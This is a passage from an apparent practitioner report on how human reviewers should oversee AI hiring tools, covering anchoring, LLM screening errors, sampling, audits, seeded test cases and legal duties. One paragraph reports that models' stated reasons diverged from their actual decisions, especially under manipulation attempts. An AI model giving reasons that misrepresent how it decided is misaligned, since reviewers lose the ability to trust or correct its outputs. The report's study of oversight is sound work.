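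A provisional judgment therefore helps an employer detect anchoring, though it doesn't prevent it. If the employer stores both the provisional and final judgments, it can see how often the tool changed a reviewer's mind and, where it later learns the right answer, whether the change was an improvement.

The opposite risk is that people defend whatever they wrote down first. The graders in the Ghanaian teacher recruitment experiment, for example, seldom adopted GPT-4's mark. The form should therefore describe the first judgment as provisional and make it as easy to change as to keep.

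Recording a judgment first also removes most of the time a tool saves, because the reviewer has to read the file as if the tool did not exist, so this approach suits dismissals, final shortlists and appeals better than the first screening of thousands of CVs. There is only weak evidence that quicker preparation, such as taking the implicit association test, works.

### What the reviewer should see

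Roy and colleagues tested which kinds of language model output carry useful information about a candidate. For each of 14 jobs, they created a résumé that met every stated requirement. They then made versions that lacked one to three required qualifications or had one to three extra ones, for a total of 210 résumés. Four language models judged every version 20 times, in several formats. Fifteen experts who compared a selection of the versions agreed with the intended order in about 80% of their judgments.

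A good tool should rate a candidate lower when a required qualification is removed. The table shows the share of the 14 jobs in which this happened, measured by a lower average score out of 100 or by fewer "shortlist" decisions.

| Model | One requirement removed: lower score | One removed: fewer shortlist decisions | Three removed: lower score | Three removed: fewer shortlist decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
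| MiniMax-M3 | 86% | 7% | 93% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79% | 50% | 100% | 86% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 79% | 0% | 100% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 71% | 100% | 79% |

A pass/fail label can hide a change that is visible in the score. For a backend software engineer, MiniMax's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the candidate lacked three required qualifications, but the model shortlisted both versions of the candidate every time. A reviewer who saw only "shortlist" could not have known that any qualifications were missing.

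A reviewer needs to know what scores have meant for the model and job under review. Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own pass/fail decisions, and it ranged from 53 for MiniMax to 73 for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, so a score of 60 could mean a pass from one model and a fail from another. A score can also look more exact than it is. GPT-OSS gave the same software résumé, with two requirements missing, 55 under one Indian surname and 78 under another, although the study found no consistent effect of caste on scores.

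A rubric that marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear should show which requirement is missing, which a score can't do. But the models often failed to detect that a required qualification was missing. Detection rates ranged from 26% for MiniMax to 87% for DeepSeek. A reviewer who relied on MiniMax's rubric would have passed many candidates who lacked qualifications it had marked as present.

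The models' comparisons depended on the order of the résumés. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and DeepSeek and Nemotron picked it less than half the time when it came first. When the models ranked four candidates, the strongest candidate did best when listed last. If a reviewer has to work from a ranking, the software should run the comparison with the candidates in several orders and show where the result changed.

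The models' stated reasons also need checking, because Roy and colleagues report that these often diverged from the decisions they accompanied. They measured this mainly in tests where someone was trying to influence the model, so their result doesn't show how often reasons and decisions diverge in ordinary screening. It still supports comparing a stated reason with the CV and not treating it as an account of how the model reached its answer.

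*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* proposes a format that would make this comparison easier. The software breaks its assessment into separate claims, links each to a passage in the candidate's documents, and marks it as supported, contradicted or unknown. If a dispatcher's CV does not mention a hazardous-goods certificate, the screen shows "unknown", which prompts the reviewer to ask about it, whereas an ordinary score would just be lower. The review also suggests that a tool should make a recommendation only when the evidence is sufficient, and otherwise show a tie, ask for a fact or leave the case to a person.

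Roy and colleagues point out that reviewers also need a defined checking task and the authority to act on what they find. Their experiment had no human reviewers, so it shows which outputs contain the relevant information but not which help people find errors.

### Explanations as a remedy

In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) found that showing people why a tool reached its result did not help them spot its mistakes in a hiring task. Across five experiments, 1,403 students and HR employees judged whether applicants met the criteria for head of quality management at a car company. Each person read 16 two-page résumés, half of them from suitable applicants. Those who received advice got it for every résumé, and it was right 75% of the time.

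In two experiments, heatmaps that coloured the words the AI supposedly found most relevant did not help people reject wrong advice, even when they had unlimited time. The researchers then tried a simpler display, with a bar for each criterion that was green if the applicant fully met it and red if not. Accuracy did not improve. People given wrong advice without the bars were less confident than people given no advice, but those who also saw the bars were more confident, so the bars seem to have removed useful doubt.

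In the experiment with bars, people without advice were right 72% of the time. People with AI advice were right 77% of the time when the advice was right (a false override rate of 23%) and 63% of the time when it was wrong (their catch rate). Three-quarters of the advice was right, so their overall accuracy was 0.75 × 77% + 0.25 × 63%, or about 73%, compared with the 75% they would have reached by accepting every recommendation.

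People with HR experience were still misled by wrong advice. In the experiment with 242 HR employees, accuracy was 68% with no advice, 71% with right advice and 56% with wrong advice. It made little difference whether the advice was presented as coming from AI or from a colleague.

Research outside HR suggests why these explanations failed. *AI Watchdog* reports five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task unaided. A heatmap doesn't meet that condition, because the reviewer still has to read the CV and compare it with the criteria. A link to the sentence cited as proof of five years' experience might, since the reviewer can check it in seconds, but this hasn't been tested in hiring. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that in diabetes prediction, explanations combined with guided reflection reduced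 overreliance and improved accuracy. An explanation may need to come with a task, such as finding the passage that supports it.

### Examining disagreements

Suppose the reviewer gave a candidate 4 out of 5 for planning and the tool gave 2. The reviewer should look for the fact that explains the difference. The tool may have missed an answer, or the reviewer may have overlooked that the candidate was describing a colleague's work. Averaging the ratings to 3 would be quick, but if either rating is based on a misreading of the evidence, the average is wrong too. The reviewer should change her rating only if she can point to something in the file that justifies the change.

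The size of a disagreement between a reviewer and the tool is a poor guide to which is right. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reviews research in which people often discounted advice that was far from their first judgment, although clinicians in another study moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it. A reviewer could therefore dismiss the tool when it has detected something important, or defer to it when it has made a gross error. A large disagreement is a reason to check the source material again.

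One way to force reflection is to have people state why the AI might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, describes earlier work in which this reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. The measures that worked best were also the ones people found most frustrating or cumbersome. In hiring, reviewers should also state why the AI might be right, because a reviewer who thinks only about the tool's possible mistakes may reverse more of its correct recommendations. To limit the frustration, an employer can ask for these reasons only when a disagreement with the tool would change the outcome.

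Agreement can also hide errors. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, from research outside HR, that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may scrutinise its reasoning less. A tool might reject a candidate because of a garbled transcript, while the reviewer rejects the same candidate for a vague answer to a different question. Because the reasons differ, the matching verdicts do not confirm each other. Even when the reviewer agrees with the tool, she should therefore check the evidence on the criterion that decided the rejection before accepting it.

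### Asking for missing context

Some questions have no answer in the file. A reviewer who cannot tell whether a career break affected a candidate's knowledge should say so, but seeing an AI score makes that less likely. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) measured this effect outside HR. In one comparison, people suspended judgment about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%, though it also made them more willing to override the advice. Reviewers should therefore be able to record "cannot tell" in their provisional judgment, before they see the score.

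One way an employer can collect the missing facts is to add an optional question to the application form, such as "Is there anything we should know to read your work history or test results correctly?" Applicants can then report circumstances that nobody anticipated, like a power cut during the test. However, applicants who are confident or have a well-informed friend are more likely to answer it.

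Letting applicants correct their data works better for factual mistakes. The employer shows them the job dates, qualifications or transcript that the software extracted and lets them mark errors. They don't have to reveal anything about their lives. The form can let them flag a transcript passage for someone to compare with the recording, but not let them rewrite it, so that they can't improve an answer afterwards.

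A follow-up question is useful when the employer can see that information is missing, and it should go to every candidate in the same position. If a two-year break raises doubt about a candidate's current knowledge of payroll rules, everyone with a break that long who otherwise meets the criteria gets the same question, such as "How have you kept up with changes to payroll rules?" Because the reviewer doesn't choose whom to ask, a candidate whose background is familiar to the reviewer has no better chance to explain than anyone else.

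Finally, the employer needs to write a rule, before the answers arrive, on what may count in the decision. For example, the rule might be that a career break with any ordinary explanation is not treated as a sign of unreliability. A candidate who was caring for a parent would then be treated the same as one who was travelling, unless the break affected their ability to do the job.

### Privacy, inconsistency and the burden of disclosure

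An employer that invites explanations will learn about illnesses, divorces and debts it does not need to know about. A reviewer who reads that a candidate has a sick child may stop counting the career break against her but start worrying about her attendance. The best protection is to ask about the effect on the job, not the cause. For example, asking "Do you hold a current licence?" establishes the relevant fact without a medical history. Where an explanation has to contain private details, someone outside the hiring decision can read it and pass on only the result, such as "do not count the gap". This requires a second member of staff and delays the decision.

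Reviewers may also treat similar explanations differently. The written rule reduces this problem, and an anonymized file of past decisions helps with cases the rule didn't foresee. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* notes that, according to research on fairness at work, applicants judge a selection procedure partly by whether it treats people consistently and whether it gives them an opportunity to perform. These two criteria conflict if a reviewer telephones one promising candidate and not another. Asking everyone in the same situation the same question avoids the conflict.

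The burden of explaining a career gap is harder to remove. A person who left work after a violent relationship may have to decide, with every application, whether to mention it to a stranger, a choice that applicants with unbroken careers never face. An employer that stops deducting points for gaps has no need to ask about them. An employer that still counts gaps can limit its questions to cases where the answer could change the result, accept a short answer such as "family reasons", and treat silence as missing information rather than a bad sign. Some people will still lose out because they prefer not to explain.

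Applicants could also lie in their explanations, but they would gain little if an explanation only removes an unsupported deduction, because they still have to meet the job's requirements. The employer can limit verification to facts that matter in themselves, such as whether an applicant holds a licence.

### Deciding and giving reasons

The reviewer returns to the criteria, enters a final rating for each and writes down what changed since the provisional judgment. One sentence and a reference to the evidence are usually enough: "Planning raised from 'cannot tell' to 3 after the follow-up answer." The reviewer should also record whether the change corrects a fact or makes an exception. Roy and colleagues point out that finding that a candidate has a qualification and waiving the requirement can both lead to an interview, but for different reasons. Without this distinction in the record,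 nobody can later tell whether the tool made an error or the employer relaxed its standards.

There is little evidence that giving reasons improves decisions. In Kupfer's experiment, the group that expected to explain its choices afterwards did no better than the others. Drawing on earlier research, Kupfer and colleagues suggest this may be because people do better when they are responsible for the process of deciding rather than the outcome. If so, "Which recording or document did you check?" is a better question than "Why did you choose this person?" Roy and colleagues also say it is still unclear whether fuller records help reviewers find errors.

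Reasons are useful even if they do not change the decision, because a rejected applicant can respond to them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes two studies in which adding a manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' reactions to the organisation, but the studies did not establish that the reviewed decisions were more accurate.

The writing takes a few minutes per case, and reviewers may resort to stock phrases. Employers should ask for the same amount of writing whether the reviewer follows the tool or overrides it, because requiring more for an override would reward agreement.

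### A candidate rejected after a faulty transcript

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out an oversight plan for a tool that transcribes recorded interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100. The tool's known weakness is poor audio, especially when the applicant's first language is not English. The plan gives the hiring manager a warning tool that monitors audio quality and word error rates. The paper presents the plan as a worked template and does not test it, but the plan fits the case of an applicant for a dispatcher's job whom such a tool has rejected with a score of 41, against a pass mark of 60. The figures and details that follow are invented.

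Before the vacancy opened, the depot manager had set three criteria: handling paperwork safely, planning, and giving instructions that drivers can understand. Each is rated from 1 to 5, and a candidate needs at least 3 on each. The candidate's accent counts under the third criterion only if it would stop a driver from understanding her.

The warning tool flags the applicant's interview for poor audio, and the file goes to a reviewer with the score hidden. The reviewer watches the recording. Asked about a driver who wants to leave without hazardous-goods papers, the applicant says, "I can't release a load without the paperwork, so I ring the customer." Partway through her account of a late delivery, traffic noise drowns her out. The reviewer enters 4 for paperwork, 4 for instructions and "cannot tell" for planning. She provisionally decides to invite the applicant if the applicant can show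 adequate planning.

The software now reveals the score of 41, with component ratings of 1 for paperwork, 2 for planning and 2 for instructions. Each rating links to a passage in the transcript. The paperwork rating links to "I can release a load without the paperwork".

The recording settles that disagreement. To understand the low rating for instructions, the reviewer compares a 200-word answer with its transcript and counts 36 mistakes, a word error rate of 18%. Several of the errors turn clear sentences into nonsense. The planning answer is incomplete in both the recording and the transcript, so neither she nor the tool has a basis for rating it. She could correct the word "can" and rerun the score, but the other errors would remain. Under Gaube's plan, the hiring manager ignores the AI evaluation in such a case and assesses the applicant independently.

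To score planning, the reviewer sends the request that this employer sends to everyone whose answer is inaudible: "We could not hear part of your reply about a late delivery. Please record it again." The question and the time limit stay the same. The applicant does not have to explain her accent, her phone or why she recorded the interview beside a road. In the new answer, she describes moving two urgent loads to another lorry and phoning the customers whose deliveries would be late. The reviewer gives her a 3.

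The final decision is to invite the applicant. The record shows that the transcript reversed the meaning of her answer about paperwork, that she re-recorded one answer because of noise, and that she meets all three criteria. It lists the override as a correction of the evidence, not an exception. The rejection would have stood, with the reason recorded, if the recording had confirmed that she would release the load or if her new answer had shown no planning.

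The review might take 30 minutes, mostly spent on the recording. It has corrected one decision, but the same fault may have affected other applicants. Under Gaube's plan, the manager reports the problem to a technician and a compliance officer. The technician monitors ratings across groups of applicants and can stop the evaluation module. The compliance officer decides whether the fault is a fairness problem.

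The procedure worked here because poor audio triggered the warning. If the only error had been "can" for "can't", the tool might not have given a warning. Software can only estimate the error rate for a new interview, because an exact figure requires a correct transcript for comparison. A fluent sentence with one wrong word looks like good transcription, so the estimate can miss the error. The applicant would have spotted the mistake at once if the employer had shown her the transcript.

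## Staffing, auditing and testing the review process

The reviewer who reversed the dispatcher's rejection had the recording, half an hour to check it and the authority to invite her. If any of these had been missing, the rejection would have stood, even under a well-designed procedure.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for overseeing an AI system effectively. The overseer needs causal power, meaning that she can change the outcome. A recruiter who hears that a transcript is wrong but cannot alter the result lacks this power. The overseer also needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the case, the tool and the possible remedies. A recruiter who sees only a score lacks this access, even if she can alter the result. The third condition is self-control, which includes staying alert enough to make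 a decision and carry it out. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer wants to reduce the risks the tool creates.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. An employer that withholds the recording therefore cannot fairly blame the reviewer for missing the error. The EDPS adopts the four conditions but replaces self-control with agency, the reviewer's ability to override the system when appropriate. The list comes from reasoning about what oversight requires, not from experiments, so an employer can use it to decide what to check but not to determine which condition matters most.

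### Authority, time and training

An employer can authorise reviewers to override an algorithm but still prevent them from doing so in practice. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Poland's public employment service used between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An HR department can reduce this risk by writing down which decisions a reviewer can change alone, such as any rejection before interview, and who decides the rest.

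Lack of authority may also change how reviewers see their role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash. A recruiter who can only confirm rejections might likewise stop seeing them as her own decisions.

An employer can find out how much time a review needs by having experienced recruiters assess 30 files without the tool. If they take a median of six minutes per file and the regular reviewers take forty seconds, the regular reviewers are probably not doing the same task. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, similarly recommends comparing the time available with the time a competent reviewer needs.

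The EDPS recommends training reviewers on cases in which the system was wrong. It cites research on industrial process control in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. By contrast, a general warning made Kupfer's participants read more without detectably improving their choices. In HR, a practice set might include a garbled transcript, a misread career break and an interrupted test. It should also include correct recommendations, or reviewers may learn to distrust everything. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls for regular practice without the machine, which could help junior recruiters who have come to depend on ChatGPT.

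### Incentives and blame

Performance targets can make review ineffective even when staff know how to do it. Australia's Robodebt system, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax and welfare records and issued debt notices to people whose figures did not match. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets prioritised volume over accuracy. A recruiter with a target for filling vacancies quickly has a similar reason to accept an AI tool's list of candidates without checking it.

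Sterz and colleagues describe another conflict, in which an HR manager must prevent unfairness but also invite only the best candidates. She cannot do both if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable. An employer can have someone without a hiring target check for fairness, although that person may know less about the job.

The work should also be bearable, because a reviewer who confirms rejections all day will find it hard to pay attention, even with good intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds principles from work design to the four conditions, on the grounds that a motivating job makes good intentions more likely. One simple change is to tell reviewers what happened to the applicants they let through.

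Reviewers must be protected from blame even when their overrides turn out badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that where an employer measures throughput, overriding should not harm a reviewer's career. The EDPS wants organisations to look beyond the last person involved for the causes of a failure. After a wrongful dismissal, an employer would ask why the screen did not show the reason for an absence, as well as why the manager signed.

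Accountability can still help, because a reviewer who expects to explain her decisions may prepare more carefully. But Sterz and colleagues warn that requiring a report after each override can also deter justified overrides. An employer could promise to discipline only reviewers who ignored the evidence, not those who checked and recorded it.

### Which applications to read

*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job, the tool passes 200 and rejects 1,800, and 5% of the rejections, or 90, are wrong. Reading every application for two minutes would take one person about 67 hours, or nearly two working weeks.

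| Files reviewed | Number | Hours | Wrong rejections among them | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 2,000 | 67 | 90 | Those the reviewer overlooks or would make herself |
| Shortlist only | 200 | 7 | 0 | Every wrong rejection |
| Scores just below the cut-off | 200 | 7 | Depends on the tool | Large errors, such as a test that lost its connection |
| Random sample of rejections | 60 | 2 | About 3 | Nearly all the others |
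| Cases flagged by an audit | 100 | 3 | Depends on the audit | Anything the audit does not test for |

Reading every rejected application does not guarantee the best result. A reviewer who catches 60% of the wrong rejections and reverses 5% of the right ones would correctly reinstate 54 applicants but also pass about 86 who should have been rejected. The employer may accept this because a wrong override at this stage leads only to an unnecessary interview, but it might not if interviews are scarce.

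A random sample is too small to rescue many people, but it can reveal that a problem exists. If 5% of rejections are wrong, the chance that a sample of 60 contains at least one is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The reviewer also has to recognise the error. If 5% of files contain an error and she catches 60% of them, she will detect an error in only 3% of files on average. Her chance of finding at least one in 60 files then falls to 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or about 84%, and she would need to review about 99 files to raise it back to 95%. Finding no errors in a sample of 60 is therefore weak reassurance, and even an error rate slightly below 5% would still mean dozens of wrongly rejected people.

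The EDPS adds that sampling usually happens after decisions have taken effect, and that errors in the files left out may go unnoticed. An employer can avoid the first problem by sampling before it sends rejections. A simple random sample of 60 would include only about three people from a group that makes up 5% of those rejected, so the employer can protect small groups by drawing extra files from them. It must then give those files less weight when it estimates the overall error rate.

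Reviewing flagged cases and also doing ordinary review of unflagged ones catches errors that either method would miss alone. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for errors in American food benefits. When the AI detected fewer errors than the study's main scenario assumed, reviewing only its flags brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, while adding ordinary review of unflagged cases brought 25. When the AI found every error it was able to detect, the figures were 21 and 27. Ordinary review still helped because there were some types of error the AI could not detect. In the hiring example, reviewing 100 flagged files and 60 random rejections would take a little over five hours.

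Reviewing only some files makes the process less fair. *Recruitment rewired*, a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, on its discussions with more than 30 employers, says that employers who include meaningful human involvement must apply it consistently to all candidates within a hiring stage. The ICO's draft guidance also treats ad hoc spot checks as insufficient, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*. Sampling is useful for quality control, but it cannot replace a person's involvement in each decision where that is required.

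### Auditing one decision at a time

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a way to choose the files a reviewer should see. The audit takes an applicant's score, then changes protected attributes such as sex and race, along with features that stand in for them, to the values of the advantaged group. Everything else stays the same. The tool scores the altered record, and the audit subtracts the new score from the original:

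shift = original score − score with the attributes changed

A negative shift means the attributes lowered the applicant's score. If the tool rejected the original record but would pass the altered one, Barach counts the applicant as harmed. One person's score in the study rose from 28.1 to 66.3 after the change, crossing the cut-off. The audit also lists how much each attribute contributed, but in this case the contributions added up to only 21.5 of the 38 points. A reviewer should not read the list as an exact breakdown, because it comes from a simplified model of the scorer.

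The test covered 14,653 decisions, of which about 132 (0.9%) were harmful in Barach's sense. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts, about 733 files, found 55% of the harmed applicants, or about 73 people. Random selection found only 6%, as did selecting people because they belonged to a disadvantaged group. Reviewing just the 1% of files with the largest shifts found half of the harmed applicants, but finding 80% required reading 34% of all files.

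The personal records in this test were real, but the hiring decisions and the harms were simulated. Barach used census data and treated an income above $50,000 as equivalent to advancing in a hiring process. A scoring model trained for the study received sex, race and age group as inputs, which a commercial hiring tool might not. A second dataset concerned criminal risk scores. Nobody assessed whether the "harmed" people could do a job.

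The 55% is also less impressive than it sounds, because whether someone counts as harmed depends entirely on the two scores that the audit calculates. An auditor with both scores could list all 132 people without ranking anyone. The result measures how well the size of the shift picks out cases that the same calculation has already identified. The share of an employer's wrong rejections that the method would find remains unknown.

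Barach also measured how well different signals identified all the decisions that the attributes had changed, whether the change helped or hurt the applicant. The measure is the chance that a signal ranks a changed decision above an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.963 for the size of the shift, 0.883 for closeness to the cut-off and 0.672 for group membership. Reading borderline files is therefore a reasonable way to look for this kind of bias, although the reviewer cannot tell from closeness to the cut-off what caused the low score.

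The audit would miss most errors of context. In the payroll example, candidate B lost points for a two-year career break, and changing B's recorded sex would not remove the break. It also would not fix a lost internet connection or a transcript that recorded "can't" as "can". Barach acknowledges that the method misses any proxy it has not been given. Correcting every flagged decision in the census data raised the selection-rate ratio for women from 0.078 to 0.449. The ratio remained far below 0.8 because education and working hours also differ between the sexes.

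An employer could extend the method by changing the career break as well. If B received candidate A's 28 points for continuous employment instead of 14, B's total would rise from 68 to 82 and pass the cut-off of 75. The audit would flag B, and a reviewer could then ask about the break. Candidate C, who also scored 68 but already had 28 points for continuous employment, would not be flagged. This extension works only for circumstances that appear in the data.

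Such flags have not yet been shown to improve human decisions. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023), which describes an earlier tool for flagging potentially unfair outputs, calls for studies with users, and Barach lists a user study as future work.

### Why an override rate proves little

Employers can check a review process against a list of requirements or by testing whether reviewers find errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) notes that a checklist takes few resources but may confirm that training took place without showing that it worked. Tests give better evidence but need time and expertise, and their results may not carry over to another tool or workplace. The paper suggests combining the two, for example by testing where a checklist leaves doubt.

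The override rate is usually the easiest figure to obtain, but it can mislead. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and two reviewers each override 60. The first corrects 40 errors and reverses 20 right recommendations. The second corrects 3 errors and reverses 57 right recommendations, which is the result she could expect from choosing files at random. Both have an override rate of 6%, but their catch rates (the share of errors they correct) are 80% and 6%.

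*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight as signal detection, a framework from psychology for studying how people distinguish a signal from noise. The framework distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones and their general readiness to object. An override rate depends on both. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, but that percentage alone cannot show whether the tool was good or the officers were inattentive.

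An override rate of zero is more informative because, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* observes, someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it.

### Seeded test cases

Airport security offers a model for measuring how often reviewers catch errors. Software adds fake threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then shows screeners whether they spotted them. The European Data Protection Supervisor regards this as a way to keep people attentive when real threats are rare.

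An HR department can do the same with seeded test cases. It might take an old file, change the personal details, and add a transcript that reverses the meaning of one answer. People who know the job must agree that the planted error is an error, so a disputed judgment about someone's potential won't work. Some cases should test whether reviewers notice context, such as a disconnection in the log that could explain a low test score. The department also needs files where the AI's recommendation is right, to measure how often reviewers wrongly override it. Reviewers should know that test cases exist but not which files they are, and someone must remove them before interviews are arranged.

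If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, her measured catch rate is 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81% (the 95% confidence interval). A colleague who catches 15 of 20 is therefore not clearly better. If the whole team catches 60 of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 70%. Small tests are useful for feedback and for finding types of error that everyone misses, but they are a poor basis for ranking or disciplining individuals.

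Seeded errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, because the person who planted them had to think of them first. A high catch rate is weak evidence that reviewers would catch errors nobody anticipated.

### Second reviews, outcomes and groups

A blind second review can reveal some of the unexpected errors. Another reviewer assesses the same file without seeing the tool's output or the first verdict. High agreement is less impressive than it looks when most files lead to rejection. Two people who each reject 90% of files would agree 82% of the time even if their choices were unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 88%, they have covered a third of the distance between chance and perfect agreement:

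(0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

Statisticians call this figure Cohen's kappa. A low value shows that the result depends heavily on who reads the file. Two reviewers with the same prejudice can still get a high value, because it measures only how consistent they are.

To get evidence from outside the review team, an employer can compare the later performance of people hired after an override with that of its other hires, as Hoffman and colleagues did with tenure. There will often be few such hires, and applicants who stayed rejected have no performance to compare. The employer can address this by letting the random sample of rejected applicants take the next stage of the process, such as a work-sample test, with a real chance of being hired. Their results show what the tool and its reviewers would otherwise have missed.

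Each measure also needs to be broken down by group, because a good average can hide a low catch rate for some applicants, such as those with accents. Reviewers' effect on selection is easier to measure. If the tool passes 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the selection-rate ratio is 0.75. If review raises those numbers to 36 and 42, the ratio rises to 0.86, although this does not show that reviewers passed the right people.

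A ratio from a handful of people means little, so an employer should decide beforehand how many decisions it needs before a gap triggers an investigation. The ICO expects monthly bias reviews in recruitment, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. A small firm could look at its figures monthly but pool several months before drawing conclusions. A change of staff or a major update to the tool is a reason to repeat the seeded tests.

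### One reviewer or two

The EDPS recommends considering the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks an important decision. The effect depends on how the two verdicts are combined. In the earlier example, 90 of the 1,800 rejections were wrong. If each reviewer has a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 5%, and they make their mistakes independently, the results are as follows.

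| Rule | Wrong rejections corrected | Right rejections reversed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 54 | 86 |
| Either of two can reverse | 76 | 167 |
| Both must agree to reverse | 32 | 4 |

Letting either reviewer reverse a decision suits cases where a missed error would do serious harm, such as dismissals. Requiring both to agree suits a tool that is usually right, but it leaves most of the people the tool wrongly rejects without a remedy. Requiring agreement need not double the work, because the second reviewer has to read only the 140 or so files where the first wants to reverse the decision. Mixing in some files where the first reviewer confirmed the decision would keep the second from knowing her verdict.

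Real reviewers do not err independently, because they may share a prejudice or each assume that the other has checked. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight template to hiring, they found a risk that neither of the two designated overseers would take full responsibility. Each overseer therefore needs a specific task. For example, one could check the transcript and the other the work history.

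### Diverse panels and local knowledge

Reviewers with different backgrounds should miss different things, which is the case for a diverse panel. Sterz and colleagues count social and cultural knowledge as part of epistemic access when a reviewer needs it to judge a risk. Someone who grew up with Indian English can explain that "passed out" means "graduated", and a former night dispatcher will know why the forklift was late.

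But a reviewer's background alone is not a reliable safeguard. A biased tool can lead reviewers to discriminate against their own compatriots, as it did in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, and local reviewers can share local prejudices. The EDPS reports that collective decisions can reduce individual biases but do not guarantee greater competence. If junior members of a panel defer to the manager, the panel may add no independent judgment, so members should record their views before discussing the case.

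There is little direct evidence that diverse panels correct more of a hiring tool's errors than other panels do. An employer can test this by having reviewers separately assess the same cases, which contain planted errors, and checking which combinations of reviewers would have caught the most. It may find that adding someone who understands shift work helps more than adding a recruiter of a different nationality. If it consulted colleagues only when a file required their knowledge, it would also avoid making a few minority employees responsible for every difficult case.

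People who run the tool should not be the only ones to judge how well it works. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers be organisationally separate from the team that builds or operates the system. The EDPS takes principles from the legal scholar Johann Laux, including a limit on how long people serve as auditors or on review panels, so that they do not become too close to the institution they check. The drawback of rotation in HR is that a reviewer who leaves after a year takes her knowledge of the tool's faults with her.

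### Worker representatives

The EDPS also favours involving worker representatives in the design and use of hiring and work-management systems. Representatives often know why a measure misrepresents the job, and may find it easier than a junior HR officer to challenge a manager. The case for involving them rests on this knowledge and position, not on evidence that they reduce errors.

Representatives usually speak for current employees, whose interests can differ from those of applicants, and an employee may not want a colleague to read about her illness. Representatives can still help choose the criteria, propose seeded cases based on problems that staff report, and examine pooled results, all without opening individual files. In a disputed dismissal, the employee could decide whether a representative sees the file.

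## What the law requires of the human reviewer

Some laws on automated decisions don't apply when a person really makes the decision, so disputes under them are usually about whether the person's involvement was real. Others apply even when a person decides, and specify when the employer must involve a human reviewer or what the reviewer must be able to do.

| Law | HR decisions covered | When a person must be involved | In force on 6 December 2026? |
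|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Significant decisions that software makes alone | Before the decision, or on request where an exception allows automation | Yes |
| UK data protection law | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | On request | Yes |
| Quebec's privacy act for businesses | Decisions that software makes alone | On request | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Hiring, promotion, dismissal, task allocation, monitoring | While the tool is in use | No, starts 2 December 2027 for HR tools |
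| EU Platform Work Directive | Decisions about people who work through digital platforms | Before closing or suspending an account, and on request | Depends on national law, due by 2 December 2026 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Employment decisions that a tool materially influences | On request after a bad outcome, where commercially reasonable | No, starts 1 January 2027 |
| California's privacy rules | Hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal where technology replaces human decisions | On appeal, if the employer offers this in place of an opt-out | No, duties start 1 January 2027 |
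| California's SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal, but not hiring | Before the employer acts, if it relies primarily on the tool | No, starts 1 July 2027 |

### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example, so the article would cover a chatbot that rejects applicants on its own.

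An employer may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, accepted in its guidelines that a company with tens of thousands of applications might need software to remove the irrelevant ones. An applicant rejected under the contract or consent exception can obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. But the reviewer then gets involved only if the applicant asks after being rejected.

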